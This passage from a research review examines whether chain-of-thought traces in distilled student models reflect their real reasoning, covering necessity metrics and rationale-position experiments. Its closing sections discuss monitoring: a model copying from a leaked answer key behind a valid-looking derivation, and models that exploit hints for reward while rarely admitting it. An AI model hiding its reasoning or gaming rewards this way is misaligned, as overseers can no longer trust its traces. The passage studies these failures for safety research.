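The main measure, necessity, compares the probability of the model's answer with its trace (*p*<sub>orig</sub>) and after an instruction not to reason (*p*<sub>nec</sub>):

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{nec}}}{-(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{nec}})}$$

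If the answer has a probability of 0.95 with the trace and 0.10 without it, necessity is 0.96. If the two probabilities are equal, necessity is zero. A second measure replaces the trace with unrelated reasoning of the same length, and is meant to detect reasoning that happens out of sight while the model writes filler. A third rewords the trace, and is meant to detect encoded reasoning. The researchers also trained models to have these two faults.

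On all three tasks, necessity fell in the post-hoc model relative to the baseline as training went on, so the measure detected the fault the researchers had built in. However, they compared averages over many questions and didn't set a threshold for diagnosing an unfamiliar model.

The formula can also exaggerate the trace's effect when a model is nearly certain. If an answer has a probability of 0.999 with the trace and 0.99 without it, the formula gives a necessity of 0.82, even though the trace made almost no difference. Comparing each model with its own starting point, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

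A more important limit for answer-conditioned training is that the correct answer stayed in the prompt during testing, so the model could copy it even when the researchers told it not to reason. The effect grew during training, which suggests that the prompt alone probably doesn't explain all of it and that the model may have learned to rely more on the answer it was shown. But an ordinary student model has no answer in its prompt when in use. On these three tasks, it would have to work the answer out, and its trace might well be necessary. The experiment shows that the measure can detect a model that copies a visible answer, but not that training on answer-conditioned traces produces post-hoc reasoning.

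### Students that answer first and explain afterwards

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) studied student models that had to answer unaided. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct multiple-choice questions along with the correct answers and asked it to explain each answer. They then trained three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on the answers and these short rationales. Some students learned to write the rationale before the answer, and others after it.

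The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three students. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and QuaRel covers physical comparisons, such as which of two surfaces is rougher.

| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Answer, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Scrambled rationale, then answer | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
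| Answer, then scrambled rationale | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

Student models did best when the rationale came after the answer. The rationale therefore couldn't have affected the answer, and a user could stop the model before it wrote one. In this position, scrambling the rationale's words hardly affected performance, and neither did keeping only the 15 tokens that contributed most to predicting the answer, out of an average of 36. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can throw a baseball faster, the tokens kept included "strength", "throw", "baseball" and "faster".

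The rationales must therefore have helped during training, by teaching the student to associate useful words with the question and its answer. Words that only resembled the answer didn't help, so the content of the rationales mattered, whether or not it formed a valid argument. If training on rationales improves a student's accuracy, that isn't evidence that the student reasons with them.

The comparison between the two positions is less informative than it looks. Wadhwa and colleagues prompted the teacher with examples that all opened with the answer, such as "The answer is C because", and the teacher followed this pattern in the rationale they show for the baseball question. If most rationales began that way, even the students that wrote the rationale first gave their answer in the first few words. The experiment didn't test rationales that derive the answer before stating it.

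The drop in accuracy when scrambled rationales came before the answer doesn't show that students used the intact rationales. QuaRel has two options per question, so guessing would score about 50%. The students scored 33%, probably because many responses contained no usable answer. When the researchers masked a large share of the words instead of scrambling them, the students often wrote mask tokens until they reached the length limit.

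These experiments used short questions and student models with at most about 2 billion parameters. On long maths problems, by contrast, a model often can't state the answer before working through the steps. That may be why removing the reasoning steps from the training traces did so much harm in the experiments by Li, Cao and colleagues.

Wadhwa and colleagues cite work from the same period that also found that rationales work better after the answer. The closest later parallel is *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which trained models on grade-school maths with traces that a program can verify. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace but solved 82% of problems like those in the training set. When a tenth of the words in certain sentences of the training traces were shuffled, the models were nearly as accurate as those trained on clean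 traces, but they also never wrote a valid trace. Even models trained only on clean traces wrote invalid traces for 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems.

Writing a trace may help a model even when the trace is invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cautions that its experiments don't measure faithfulness, since the model may have done useful computation internally while it wrote.

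The amount of training may also matter. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) followed models as they learned to compare and sort, and found that for a period they gave correct answers with wrong traces. This mismatch disappeared late in training. A student that sees its traces only once, like the ones Lee and colleagues trained, might stop training before that point.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the faithfulness of two students that differ only in whether the writer of their training traces was given the answer. Related results are mixed. In Lee and colleagues' work, the student trained on traces written with the answer stated its own answers early more often than the student trained on traces written without it, which would fit post-hoc reasoning. But SCOTT's students, which also learned from rationales written with the answer, relied on their own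 rationales more than a student trained on human-written ones did. Peng and colleagues measured how much the writer depended on the answer, not whether the student's traces were faithful, and they warn that people could misuse such measures to make explanations look more reliable than they are.

The two sets of traces for Lee and colleagues' 935 problems would suit such a comparison. Researchers could take new problems that both students solve, cut or corrupt the students' traces, and see whose answers change more. They would first have to remove any explicit statement of the answer from the traces, because a student that states its answer early would otherwise keep it after any later cut, even if it had needed the reasoning to reach it.

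### Does it matter if an explanation is post-hoc?

For many readers, it may not matter whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer. A proof is valid if each step follows, even if the mathematician guessed the theorem years before proving it. Someone studying for a medical exam wants to know why a drug is the right choice, and can check the explanation against a textbook. GPT-4's rationales for MMedBench could be useful to that reader even though GPT-4 had seen the answers. Similarly, traces used as training data need steps that a student model can learn from, whether or not they show how the answer was reached.

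This defence works best when the reader can check every step and the steps lead to only one answer. Many decisions are not like that. If two job applicants are both suitable, a model can write a true and sensible case for either, so checking the case it wrote won't show why the model chose that applicant.

Someone monitoring a model also wants to know what the model is doing and why. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Suppose a model finds a leaked answer key, copies an answer from it, and writes a correct chemical derivation. Someone checking the chemistry would find nothing wrong and never learn about the leak.

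Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young summarizes, take a middle position. They hold that a trace can be very informative for monitoring without exactly mirroring the model's computation, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour people worry about. In Young's tests, the models acknowledged the two hints that involved rule-breaking more often than the other hints, but still failed to acknowledge them in more than a fifth of cases. Chen, Benton and colleagues report a less reassuring result. Their model that had learned to exploit hints for reward almost never admitted it, and that behaviour is the most important for a monitor to catch. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute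 had expected.
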